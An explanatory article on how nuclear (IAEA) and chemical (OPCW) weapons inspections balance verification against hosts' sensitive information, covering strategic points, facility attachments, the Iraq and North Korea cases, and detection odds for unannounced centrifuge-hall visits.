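# Managed access and the protection of sensitive information in nuclear and chemical weapons inspections

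## What inspectors need to see and what hosts want to protect

Managed access lets inspectors check whether a site complies with a treaty while the host (the inspected state and the site's operator) keeps its unrelated secrets. The two sides limit where the inspectors go, when they arrive, what they look at, which data they take, or which of them may enter. Two treaty texts from the 1990s use the term: the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements. Both leave much of the detail for the inspectors and the host to negotiate.

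### The two inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency and, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the agency's checks that no one diverts this material to weapons. The state declares what it holds, and inspectors audit the records, take measurements and samples, and put seals and cameras on material they have verified. A state can also conclude an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access. In June 2025, by the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards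 agreements in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does the same kind of work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they have. OPCW inspectors watch the destruction of the weapons and of the plants that made them. They also visit ordinary chemical factories, because some chemicals that a weapons programme needs have civil uses too. The Convention sorts the chemicals of concern into three schedules, each with its own inspection rules. If one party suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection on the other's territory, and the other may not refuse.

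### Correct and complete

Both organisations begin with a declaration by the state, which can mislead by including a false entry or by leaving something out. Suppose a state declares 400 fuel assemblies in a storage pond. Inspectors can test whether the declaration is correct by counting and measuring the assemblies. These checks cannot show whether the declaration is complete, because the state could have a second pond that it never mentioned.

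The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists what the agency tries to detect in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Before the 1990s the agency concentrated on declared sites. After some states with such agreements were found to have nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, it began a programme in 1993 to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. That work led to the 1997 model Additional Protocol. The protocol mainly added tools, since comprehensive safeguards agreements already gave the agency a mandate covering all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not.

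Completeness is much harder to establish. Of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force during 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 states, it reached that conclusion only for declared material. This is not a finding against those states, because the agency draws the wider conclusion only after a comprehensive evaluation and may not yet have grounds for it. Even the wider conclusion is not proof, because the agency promises "credible assurances" and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

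The difference affects how easily a host can protect its secrets. Inspectors checking correctness visit the same known places repeatedly, so the host can settle in advance which door they use and which machines stay covered. To check completeness, they may also visit a building where no nuclear material has ever been. If the host is honest, everything in that building is irrelevant to the treaty, and some of it may be very sensitive for other reasons.

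### How much material, and how often to look

Inspectors cannot account for every gram in a large plant, so the IAEA plans its work around a threshold called a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. The threshold for plutonium is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below 20 percent, it is the amount that contains 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture and differ from critical masses, the amounts that will sustain a chain reaction.

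The threshold for uranium covers only its uranium-235 content, so the total weight of a significant quantity depends on the enrichment. At 60 percent, it is about 42 kg (25 ÷ 0.6). The IAEA estimated that Iran held 441 kg (972 pounds) of uranium enriched up to that level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). That is between ten and eleven significant quantities, which fits IAEA director general Rafael Grossi's warning that the stockpile could allow as many as ten bombs.

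How often inspectors must look depends on how fast a state could turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates this conversion time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for material in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. According to the older glossary text reproduced in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, these estimates assume that the state has prepared everything else: the conversion plants exist, technicians have rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and the non-nuclear components are ready. Detection time, the time within which the agency should notice a diversion, should roughly match conversion time.

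The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets a detection goal of one month for unirradiated highly enriched uranium and for plutonium separated from spent fuel, three months for either material while it is still in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These goals apply where a state has no Additional Protocol, or where the agency has not concluded that the state has no undeclared material or activities. In other states, the agency can accept longer intervals.

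By the agency's own estimate, a fully prepared state that removed a significant quantity of metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished components before the next one. The gap between the conversion time and the one-month interval is somewhat smaller than it looks, because conversion time excludes transporting the material and assembling the device, and few states would have everything else ready. Still, the monthly goal explains why inspectors need to visit a store of highly enriched uranium about twelve times a year and cannot accept a single thorough visit. The host has to protect the same secrets each time.

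### Four kinds of sensitive information

Concern for trade secrets is older than the NPT. The IAEA's 1965 safeguards rules, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), required the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". In a chemical plant, the secret may be in the product itself. A full laboratory analysis of a sample from a reactor vessel could reveal a company's catalyst or an unpatented intermediate, although the inspector only needs to know whether the vessel has held a scheduled chemical.

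Inspections also need to avoid spreading knowledge that would help others build weapons. In a uranium enrichment plant, fast-spinning gas centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. An inspector who studied their construction closely could take home information useful to a weapons programme. The IAEA therefore designed its unannounced visits to centrifuge halls to detect the diversion of one significant quantity while protecting technical information about the enrichment process. Hiding these details serves the purpose of the NPT as well as the host's interest.

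Hosts also want to protect national security secrets unrelated to the treaty, such as the communications equipment in a military building that inspectors have asked to enter. The American rules on nuclear inspections, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, list "activities of direct national security significance" among the things managed access may protect, separately from commercial information and from information that could help weapons spread. This protection creates a difficulty for inspectors because the visit is meant to test the host's claim that what it is hiding is irrelevant to the treaty.

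Of the four kinds of information, the kind useful for a military attack is the hardest to reconcile with inspection. In November 2026, after Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites the year before, Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed amid American threats of further attacks. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026), it also demanded confidentiality and complained of a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A trade secret or a radar console is usually irrelevant to an inspection, so a host can cover it without hindering the inspectors much. But the IAEA has to establish where a uranium stockpile is, which an attacker would also want to know. A shroud cannot protect that information, so any protection has to come from controlling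 it after the inspectors have it. The 1965 rules, for example, forbid the agency to pass what it learns to any state, but they make an exception for its Board of Governors, which consists of states, to the extent that safeguards require.

### How managed access works

Article 7 of the Additional Protocol allows managed access for three purposes: to keep information that could help spread weapons from getting out, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. These arrangements may not prevent the IAEA from doing what it must to give credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the host of a challenge inspection may likewise take the measures necessary to protect national security, but it must allow the greatest degree of access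 it can and may not use the protections to conceal a violation.

The techniques differ in what they restrict.

| Limit on | Techniques | What inspectors still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Agreed strategic points (places where inspectors can make the measurements that safeguards need), designated entrances, a set number of buildings that inspectors pick | Measurements at chosen places, or a sample of the site |
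| Time | Notice before arrival, caps on the number and length of visits | Snapshots, with seals and cameras to cover the intervals |
| View | Shrouds over equipment, papers put away, a look from the doorway | The size, layout and general use of a room |
| Data | Computers logged off, sample analysis confined to the presence or absence of listed chemicals | An answer to one question in place of the full reading |
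| Persons | The state's right to reject a proposed inspector, entry for one member of the team | One trained witness, whose account colleagues cannot check for themselves |

Most of the techniques for view, data and persons appear in the Convention's rules on challenge inspections. Writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, in July 2015, Tariq Rauf noted that the drafters of the nuclear Additional Protocol drew on those rules, and that the IAEA's Board had never approved detailed procedures for managed access. The protective measures he suggested for Iran follow the Convention's list almost item by item, with nuclear material in place of scheduled chemicals.

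Limits on where inspectors may go can weaken an inspection less than the share of closed buildings suggests, provided that the inspectors choose which buildings to enter. If they may enter five of a site's 20 buildings and choose at random, they have a 25 percent chance of entering a single building where the host has hidden something. If the illicit work occupies three buildings, the chance that they enter at least one of them is about 60 percent. The host cannot lower these odds by preparing a few show buildings, because it does not know which buildings the inspectors will choose. The calculation assumes that the host has no time to move things after the inspectors have chosen.

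Limits on data can be the strictest. An information barrier, a device built for measuring nuclear warheads, receives a secret measurement and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

### The duty to offer another way

Inspectors cannot tell from a shroud whether it covers a radar console or a piece of weapons equipment. If restrictions carried no obligation, an honest host and a cheating one would behave identically, and inspectors would learn nothing from either. A host that restricts access therefore usually takes on a duty to show its compliance in some other way.

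Under the OPCW text, a host that gives less than full access in a challenge inspection must make "every reasonable effort" to provide alternative means of clearing up the suspicion. It must make the same effort to demonstrate that any object, building, container or vehicle it has kept from full view has no connection with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the entrance. For certain locations, the Additional Protocol similarly requires a state that cannot grant access to try without delay to satisfy the IAEA by other means or at an adjacent place. Comprehensive safeguards agreements contain an older version, for unusual circumstances in which a state needs to restrict access for an extended period. The state and the agency must then promptly arrange for the agency to do its job within the restriction, and the director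 general reports the arrangement to the Board.

The weak point is the phrase "every reasonable effort," which requires the host to try but not to convince the inspectors. The Convention lets the host decide whether to partially remove a shroud. Inspectors cannot compel a better demonstration, but they can report that the one they got was inadequate.

Inspection arrangements differ in five ways. The first is who chooses the place. The two sides may have fixed it years earlier, or the inspectors or a suspicious neighbour may name it. The second is how much notice the host gets, which ranges from a week for some routine nuclear inspections to none at all. The longer the notice, the more a cheating host can move. The third is what the host hides, and whether the same cover could also conceal a violation. The fourth is who keeps the data, which may be the host, the inspectorate, or neither without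 the other's consent. The fifth is what follows a refusal. The IAEA treats denial of access to which it has a right as a possible anomaly, a condition that may prevent it from reaching a conclusion about the state. Governments decide what happens after that. On 9 September 2026 diplomats disclosed that the agency's 35-nation Board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations. The Board had last taken that step 20 years before, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

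## Inspection points fixed in advance: facility attachments and facility agreements

Most nuclear inspections happen at places that the IAEA and the host state agreed on in advance, sometimes before the plant opened. This practice is based on INFCIRC/153, the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which the agency's Board approved in 1971. According to the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, inspectors on routine inspections "shall have access only to the strategic points" that the two sides have listed in the subsidiary arrangements, and to the plant's records. These arrangements are the working documents under a safeguards agreement, with a general part for the whole state and a facility attachment for each plant, which names the points.

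The agency chooses the strategic points while it studies the plant's design. Under normal conditions, these points together must yield the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. The word "sufficient" benefits the host, because inspectors who already have enough information have no claim to see more.

### Why industrial states wanted the limit

The IAEA's 1965 rules applied only to particular plants and materials, often imported ones, but they could give inspectors a right of access to a large reactor at all times. The NPT then extended safeguards to all peaceful nuclear work in the non-nuclear-weapon states. West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries to compete with American, British and French firms. They feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets but not those of their competitors, whose governments had no duty under the treaty to accept inspections.

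A committee of member states began drafting the new model in June 1970. Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, recalled a year later that the task had looked simple on paper, since the committee only had to write negotiating guidelines for the director general, but proved difficult. His government had some leverage because it withheld ratification of the NPT until the IAEA had signed a safeguards agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, in 1973.

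The committee agreed that the agency could follow all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, in exchange for limits on how it did so. INFCIRC/153 repeats the 1965 promise to protect commercial and industrial secrets and adds "other confidential information". The agency may request only the minimum data it needs, must keep routine inspections to a minimum, and must let the state's representatives accompany its inspectors. States on both sides of the Cold War adopted the limit on access. The Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), East Germany's law gazette, printed it almost word for word in Article 76 of that country's agreement.

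### From questionnaire to facility attachment

The state first sends the IAEA design information, a description of the plant, on a standard form. The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2013) for conversion and fuel fabrication plants asks about the process, the fabrication method and how the operator takes samples. It also asks for flow diagrams that mark the areas containing nuclear material. *DIQ Conversion and/or Fuel Fabrication Plants*, the form from the British nuclear regulator ONR, requests maps of the perimeter, the neighbouring buildings, and the roads and railways. A completed questionnaire would interest a competitor or an attacker, and the IAEA's form is marked "confidential when completed".

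Inspectors then compare the description with the building. An IAEA guide on supporting inspectors in the field describes how they walk through the plant with the drawings, measure rooms and tanks, check pipes and ventilation ducts, and sometimes photograph the forms before builders pour the concrete. These visits go beyond the strategic points to rooms that hold no nuclear material, and the agency repeats them throughout the plant's life. The limit on routine access therefore does little to hide the layout and mainly keeps inspectors from repeatedly watching the process run.

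The agency and the state divide the plant into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure everything that crosses an area's boundary and, when necessary, take inventory of what is inside. The agency then chooses key measurement points, which are strategic points for measuring material as it moves or while it is in storage. If a step involves commercially sensitive information, the state can ask for a special balance area around it. Inspectors can then measure what enters and leaves that step without studying the machinery in between. The operator must still account for the material held up inside.

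The agency and the state record the results in the facility attachment, which they negotiate from a model text for that type of plant. It covers:

- the balance areas and measurement points, and how the operator must describe each kind of batch
- the reports the state owes, including special reports on possible losses, and the changes to the plant that it must announce in advance
- the installation of seals, cameras and other equipment
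- the number and type of routine inspections, and what inspectors do during them
- the division of costs, and when the agency tells the state its findings

Only a few people are allowed to read the finished facility attachment. INFCIRC/153 carries over the 1965 secrecy rule, so the agency may share its details only with its Board and the staff who need them. The operator may also have a copy. Under the American rules in FindLaw's *Facility attachments*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives one to the plant's licensee. The IAEA's website has a model attachment for a nuclear power plant that anyone can read, but it does not show how closely the agency watches any particular reactor.

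The host has a reason to finish the negotiation. Until the two sides fix the strategic points, inspectors checking the state's initial report may go to any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. The agency calls these visits ad hoc inspections.

### When design information is due, and where it stays

Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements sets the deadline for states to submit design information. The original 1976 version normally required it no later than 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material. A state could therefore build almost the whole plant before telling the agency, and by then inspectors could no longer see inside the walls or request inexpensive design changes.

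The Board called for earlier notice in 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq. Modified Code 3.1, as quoted in an IAEA (2016) guide to providing information, requires preliminary design information "as soon as the decision to construct, or to authorize construction, has been taken". The agency also expects a questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, with updates as the work proceeds. The change matters most when satellite images show an undeclared building site. The original version lets the state reply that its deadline has not arrived, whereas the modified version makes an undeclared nuclear plant a breach from the day the state decides to build it. Iran later stopped applying the modified version, which reopened this gap.

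Some drawings are too sensitive for the host state to send to Vienna. INFCIRC/153 lets the state ask the IAEA to study them in the country, provided they remain "available for ready further examination by the Agency on premises of the State". Inspectors can leave these drawings, along with sensitive photographs they have taken, at the plant under an IAEA seal. The state keeps custody, and the seal lets inspectors confirm on their next visit that nobody has swapped the drawings. This slows analysis, because a specialist in Vienna with a question about a pipe cannot simply look at the original.

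### A fuel plant with four measurement points

Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4 percent. It receives uranium hexafluoride in large cylinders and converts it into uranium dioxide powder. Workers press the powder into pellets, bake them, grind them to size, load them into metal tubes called rods, and bundle the rods into fuel assemblies. In a booklet on safeguards at nuclear plants, the IAEA (1985) divided a medium-sized plant of this kind into three balance areas: the feed store, the process area, and the area for assembly and product storage. Four of the points where inspectors can check the flow are these:

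| Point | What inspectors can check | What they learn | What this point does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of cylinders | Weight, seals, enrichment | How much uranium the plant received | Prices and contract terms |
| Transfer from store to process | Weights and records | How much uranium went into production | How the conversion equipment works |
| Loading of pellets into rods | Enrichment and quantity of uranium, rod by rod | How much uranium has become countable items | Press and furnace settings |
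| Shipment of assemblies | Serial numbers, neutron measurements | How much uranium left the plant | How the fuel performs in a reactor |

The state does not report movements within a balance area to the IAEA, which spares the operator a good deal of disclosure. The powder can go back and forth between the mill and the press, and the agency's accounts stay the same until material crosses the area's boundary.

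The accounts are tested when the operator takes stock, usually about once a year. Production stops for a few days while workers clean out the process lines, then measure and label everything on hand. Inspectors check a random sample. The agency then looks at this difference:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant began with 50 tonnes of uranium, received 300 and shipped 295, its books show 55 tonnes. If the stocktaking finds 54.8 tonnes, 200 kg is unaccounted for. At 4 percent enrichment, that contains 8 kg of uranium-235, about a tenth of a significant quantity. The difference could be due to theft, but it could also be due to powder stuck to equipment or to the error in every measurement.

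The larger the plant, the larger a loss must be for this method to detect it. Suppose the standard error of the balance is 0.3 percent of the uranium passing through, or 900 kg. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error, or roughly 3 tonnes (1.6 significant quantities). At a plant a third the size, they could detect a loss of about half a significant quantity. Likewise, the IAEA's goals in 1985 were one significant quantity or less at most fuel plants, but up to a few at some large ones.

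Inspectors can catch some tricks without relying on the balance. If the operator replaces enriched powder with natural uranium, a gamma-ray measurement reveals the difference. If it borrows rods from another balance area to fill a gap, inspectors can check both areas at the same time.

The host also has a say in the amount of inspection. INFCIRC/153 would allow up to 292 inspector-days a year at the plant in this example, a base of 100 plus 0.4 for each of its 480 effective kilograms. Effective kilograms are the weight of the uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment, here 300,000 kg × 0.04² = 480. The IAEA gave a figure of only 70 to 80 inspector-days for a typical low-enriched fuel plant. Across all nuclear activities under safeguards in 1982, the inspection effort agreed in attachments was about a quarter of the permitted maximum.

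All of these checks begin with uranium that the operator has declared. Undeclared uranium that enters and leaves by another route may never cross a measurement point. The material balance will not reveal it, but cameras or seals may, and the agency considers this possibility when it plans inspections.

### Facility agreements at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a corresponding document, the facility agreement between a state and the OPCW. States need one for sites where they store or destroy chemical weapons, for former weapons plants under inspection, and for the few facilities allowed to make Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin. For inspected plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, which have limited civil uses, the two sides must conclude an agreement within 90 days of the initial inspection unless both consider it unnecessary. Plants that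 make Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large amounts, and other chemical plants open to inspection have an agreement only if the host state asks for one.

The agreement follows a model and sets out how a visit will proceed. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors have access to areas that include where feed chemicals arrive, the pipes leading to the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the control equipment and the waste treatment area. The agreement also specifies which records inspectors may examine and where the operator keeps them. Inspectors can request photographs, but the host's staff normally take them, and each side keeps a copy. The host's representatives are present when inspectors interview employees. For sampling, the agreement specifies who takes the sample, at which points, and where it is analysed.

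An IAEA attachment is largely an accounting plan based on measurements that must add up. The OPCW's inspectors also compare production with the declaration, but at a Schedule 2 plant much of their work is to confirm that no undeclared scheduled chemicals are present, especially those on Schedule 1. They may therefore ask to see other parts of the plant site, and the host must give access under the facility agreement or, if there is none, under the Convention's managed access rules. IAEA inspectors on a routine visit have no comparable right to go beyond the strategic points. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, approves facility agreements, whereas the IAEA settles an attachment with the state concerned.

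### What the fixed points missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the reactors and fuel stores at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and accounted for the declared fuel. But *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts that after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor there in 1981, people questioned whether safeguards would have detected military misuse of the reactor in time for anyone to act.

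After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large undeclared programme. Iraq had worked on uranium enrichment in buildings at Tuwaitha near the ones the IAEA visited, and had built an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Inspections at the strategic points could not have revealed either operation, because neither used declared material. Iraq had also irradiated undeclared uranium in a reactor under safeguards and separated a few grams of plutonium from it, far below the 8 kg threshold. This failure is more awkward for the system because the misuse took place at a facility that the IAEA inspected.

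The IAEA did better with the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel for a bomb. The war interrupted the work, and the IAEA later accounted for the fuel. Without the war, inspectors might not have given a useful warning, because they visited only about twice a year and Iraq could have started soon after a visit.

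Defenders of fixed points reply that Tarmiya was not a failure of the measurement points, because the agency designed them to follow declared material, not to search a country. The IAEA had written in its 1985 booklet that its Statute did not allow it to "search out clandestine nuclear activity in Member States". It could only check that no nuclear material flowed between the plants it inspected and any undeclared ones.

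This is a fair defence of the inspection points but a weaker one of the agency. Its mandate already covered undeclared material, and INFCIRC/153 allowed it to go beyond routine inspections. The agency had read its mandate narrowly, partly because it trusted its members. Iraq was already working on enrichment when the IAEA stated in the same booklet that states with safeguards agreements "are genuinely committed to the peaceful use of nuclear energy".

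### Special inspections and North Korea's refusal

The IAEA may also ask for a special inspection when it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections inadequate for its task. A special inspection can go beyond the strategic points and outside the declared sites. In February 1992, with Iraq in mind, the Board reaffirmed that the agency had this right.

INFCIRC/153 makes the right hard to use quickly, because the agency must first consult the state and obtain its agreement to the extra access. If they disagree, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. When the matter is "essential and urgent", the Board can call on the state to act before the dispute is settled. If the agency still cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. These steps let the state explain itself, but they also give a state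 that is hiding something more time to move it.

North Korea tested the procedure within a year. Its safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples that inspectors took at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, indicated several operations, so it could have had more plutonium than it declared. These were ad hoc inspections, which allow wider access, because the agency was still checking North Korea's initial report. American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and that waste might have revealed how much plutonium the country had made.

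In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme. The Board declared access essential and urgent, and in March North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but a 1994 agreement with the United States postponed the question of its past plutonium production until work on two new reactors was well advanced. That agreement collapsed in 2002, before the IAEA had inspected the two sites.

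## Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

At a fuel plant, inspectors can learn most of what they need at strategic points around the edges of the process. An enrichment plant is harder to check from the edges because an operator could make bomb material inside the process. Centrifuge designs are among the most closely guarded secrets in the nuclear industry, and governments that owned the technology disagreed for more than a decade about how close inspectors could come to it. In 1983 they settled on a compromise that lets inspectors into the centrifuge halls a few times a year at short notice.

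### How a centrifuge plant works and how an operator could misuse it

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed in a thin-walled cylinder inside a casing. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move toward the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine separates only a little, so the operator pipes many of them together into a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. Natural uranium, with 0.7 percent uranium-235, enters from cylinders at a feed station. Uranium enriched to about 5 percent and a larger stream of depleted uranium, called tails, flow into other cylinders at withdrawal stations.

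*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) described the centrifuge plant that the United States was planning at Portsmouth, Ohio. Each process building would hold 48 cascades, with racks of pipes, valves and cables between the rows of centrifuges. The floor would be very crowded except for a central aisle.

Like the machines, the pipework is sensitive, because someone who knew how many machines were in each stage and how much gas passed through them could estimate how well each machine performs. But inspectors have to see much of the pipework, since an operator might reconnect it to make bomb material.

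In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (2006), Boyer, Gordon and Jo distinguish three types of violation at a plant declared to produce only low-enriched uranium.

| Violation | What the operator might do | Where inspectors could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting declared uranium | Remove material from a cylinder and falsify the records | Cylinder stores and scales |
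| Enriching undeclared feed | Attach cylinders that the IAEA does not know about | Feed and withdrawal stations |
| Producing highly enriched uranium | Change how the cascades are connected or run | The cascade hall and the gas in its pipes |

The IAEA accepts a 50 percent chance of meeting its one-year detection goal for low-enriched uranium but wants "high confidence" of meeting its one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors enter the centrifuge hall mainly to meet this stricter goal.

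### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began looking for a common approach to safeguards. The group, which also included the IAEA and Euratom, became known as the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. According to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1984), it had to find effective safeguards that would protect sensitive information without overburdening the operator. The work took about two and a half years.

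Some of the hardest negotiations were between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, partners in a joint enrichment programme under the Treaty of Almelo. They spent the safeguards project's first year trying to agree on a shared position. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found in government documents that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would conclude a facility attachment for the plant at Almelo without them. Walker accepts that the partnership slowed the talks but argues that a joint programme with limited access did more for non-proliferation than a separate Dutch deal would have done.

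Team 4, one of the project's working groups, compared different degrees of access to the halls. For the team, Gordon and colleagues considered 290 combinations of instruments, inspection places and methods, judged 84 feasible, and reduced these to ten strategies. They left strategies with no access for the team to examine later.

In the most direct method, inspectors would carry radiation detectors through the hall or install their own. In a less intrusive method, plant staff would service sealed instruments while the inspectorate checked the signals from elsewhere on the site. Staff could also carry a sealed detector from machine to machine while the inspector waited outside. This would require little advance notice, because the operator would not need to hide anything in the hall from the inspector. But the inspector would need proof that the staff had taken the detector to the right places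 and used it properly. Gordon and colleagues considered this the most technically difficult option and doubted that it was practicable.

They also thought these substitutes could replace only radiation measurements. An inspector needed to see the pipework to find out whether someone had altered it. With a suitable detector and a visual check, inspectors might be able to confirm that the plant held no highly enriched uranium, that the declared inventory was right, and that the cascades matched their design.

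The project chose limited-frequency unannounced access. Keeping visits infrequent limits how much of the technology inspectors see, and giving no warning makes it harder for an operator to schedule a violation around the visits.

### What happens on a visit

Under the 1983 rules, the operator must let inspectors into the cascade hall within two hours of their request. Inspectors can arrive at the plant unannounced or ask to enter the hall during a routine inspection. The operator knows about a routine inspection in advance, but not whether the inspectors will ask to see the hall.

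The project expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them, for plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Separative work measures the effort of enrichment. A plant with half that capacity can turn about 920 tonnes of natural uranium into 74 tonnes of 5 percent uranium annually. The rules give a range of visits rather than a number that rises with the size of the plant. In 2006, according to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA was making 6 to 10 unannounced hall visits a year, separate from its scheduled inspections.

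According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for designers and operators, inspectors in the hall confirm that there are no undeclared places for feeding or withdrawing uranium, that no undeclared pipes leave the area, and that nobody has rearranged the declared pipework. They can also take environmental samples, and they sometimes measure uranium in the hall with portable instruments during the operator's annual inventory.

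A site may have an agreed inspection route from which inspectors can see the necessary pipes but not the sensitive parts of the machines. The guide advises designers to put sampling points where inspectors can reach them and to keep the hall uncluttered. It allows operators to use curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of a particular spot would not protect the sensitive information.

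Operators or national authorities usually forbid IAEA video surveillance in the cascade halls, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). But the agency often puts temporary cameras near the feed and withdrawal stations during the annual inventory.

### The odds of catching a violation

Suppose an operator alters a cascade to make highly enriched uranium, then restores it, and an inspector in the hall could see the change for 30 days. If inspectors choose their days at random, each visit has a chance of 30/365, or about 8 percent, of falling within that period. The probability that at least one of *n* visits does so is:

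1 − (1 − 30/365)^n

The chance of detection is about 29 percent with 4 visits a year and about 64 percent with 12. The IAEA would need 27 visits a year to reach 90 percent, so even the top of the project's range would not give "high confidence" if inspectors had no other means of detection.

In the formula, each visit's date is drawn independently from the whole year. If inspectors instead chose one random day in each month, they would catch a month-long violation about 83 percent of the time, provided it began at a random moment. But an operator could exploit this schedule, because after a visit on the third of the month, it would know that no other was coming for at least four weeks.

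The two-hour delay lowers the chance of detection if the operator can hide the evidence in that time. The operator might disconnect an undeclared cylinder and wheel it away, but would struggle to rebuild the pipework of a cascade. If an inspector who arrives during the violation has only a 50 percent chance of recognising it, the chance of detection falls to about 15 percent for 4 visits and 40 percent for 12. If the evidence is visible for only 10 days, the chance with 12 visits is about 28 percent, even if every inspector recognises it.

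Environmental sampling raises the chance of detection. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory checks the cloths for tiny uranium particles enriched above the declared level. These particles can remain after the operator has restored the cascade. If they stayed detectable for 180 days, four visits would have about a 93 percent chance of finding them. Detection might still come too late for the one-month goal, because the next visit could be months away and the laboratory needs time to analyze the samples. The IAEA adopted this kind of sampling in the 1990s, so the six countries did not have it when they chose the number of visits.

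### Undeclared feed

The 1983 agreement did not address the enrichment of undeclared feed, which a material balance does not reveal. In 2006 inspectors visited centrifuge plants up to 17 to 21 times a year, counting scheduled and unannounced visits, but Boyer and colleagues judged that the visits gave inspectors no way to detect such enrichment.

Their proposal built on an idea that two American researchers had suggested for Portsmouth in 1984. Each day the operator would record the plant's status in a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer whose entries the operator could not later change. Inspectors would arrive on random days at short notice and compare the entries with the cylinders they found. To help detect undeclared feed, the operator would also record almost immediately when it attached or detached each cylinder. Cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations could start when the inspectors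 announced themselves and record anyone removing a cylinder before the inspectors reached the room.

To estimate how many inspections this would take, Boyer and colleagues imagined a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work whose operator understates its capacity by 20 percent. The hidden part could produce a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium in 19 days. They assumed that the operator would stop cheating during the 14 days of the annual inventory, which leaves 351 days. The same kind of formula then gives:

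1 − (1 − 19/351)^13 ≈ 51 percent

Thirteen inspections would therefore meet the 50 percent goal, provided the undeclared cylinders stay attached throughout the 19 days and the inspectors notice them.

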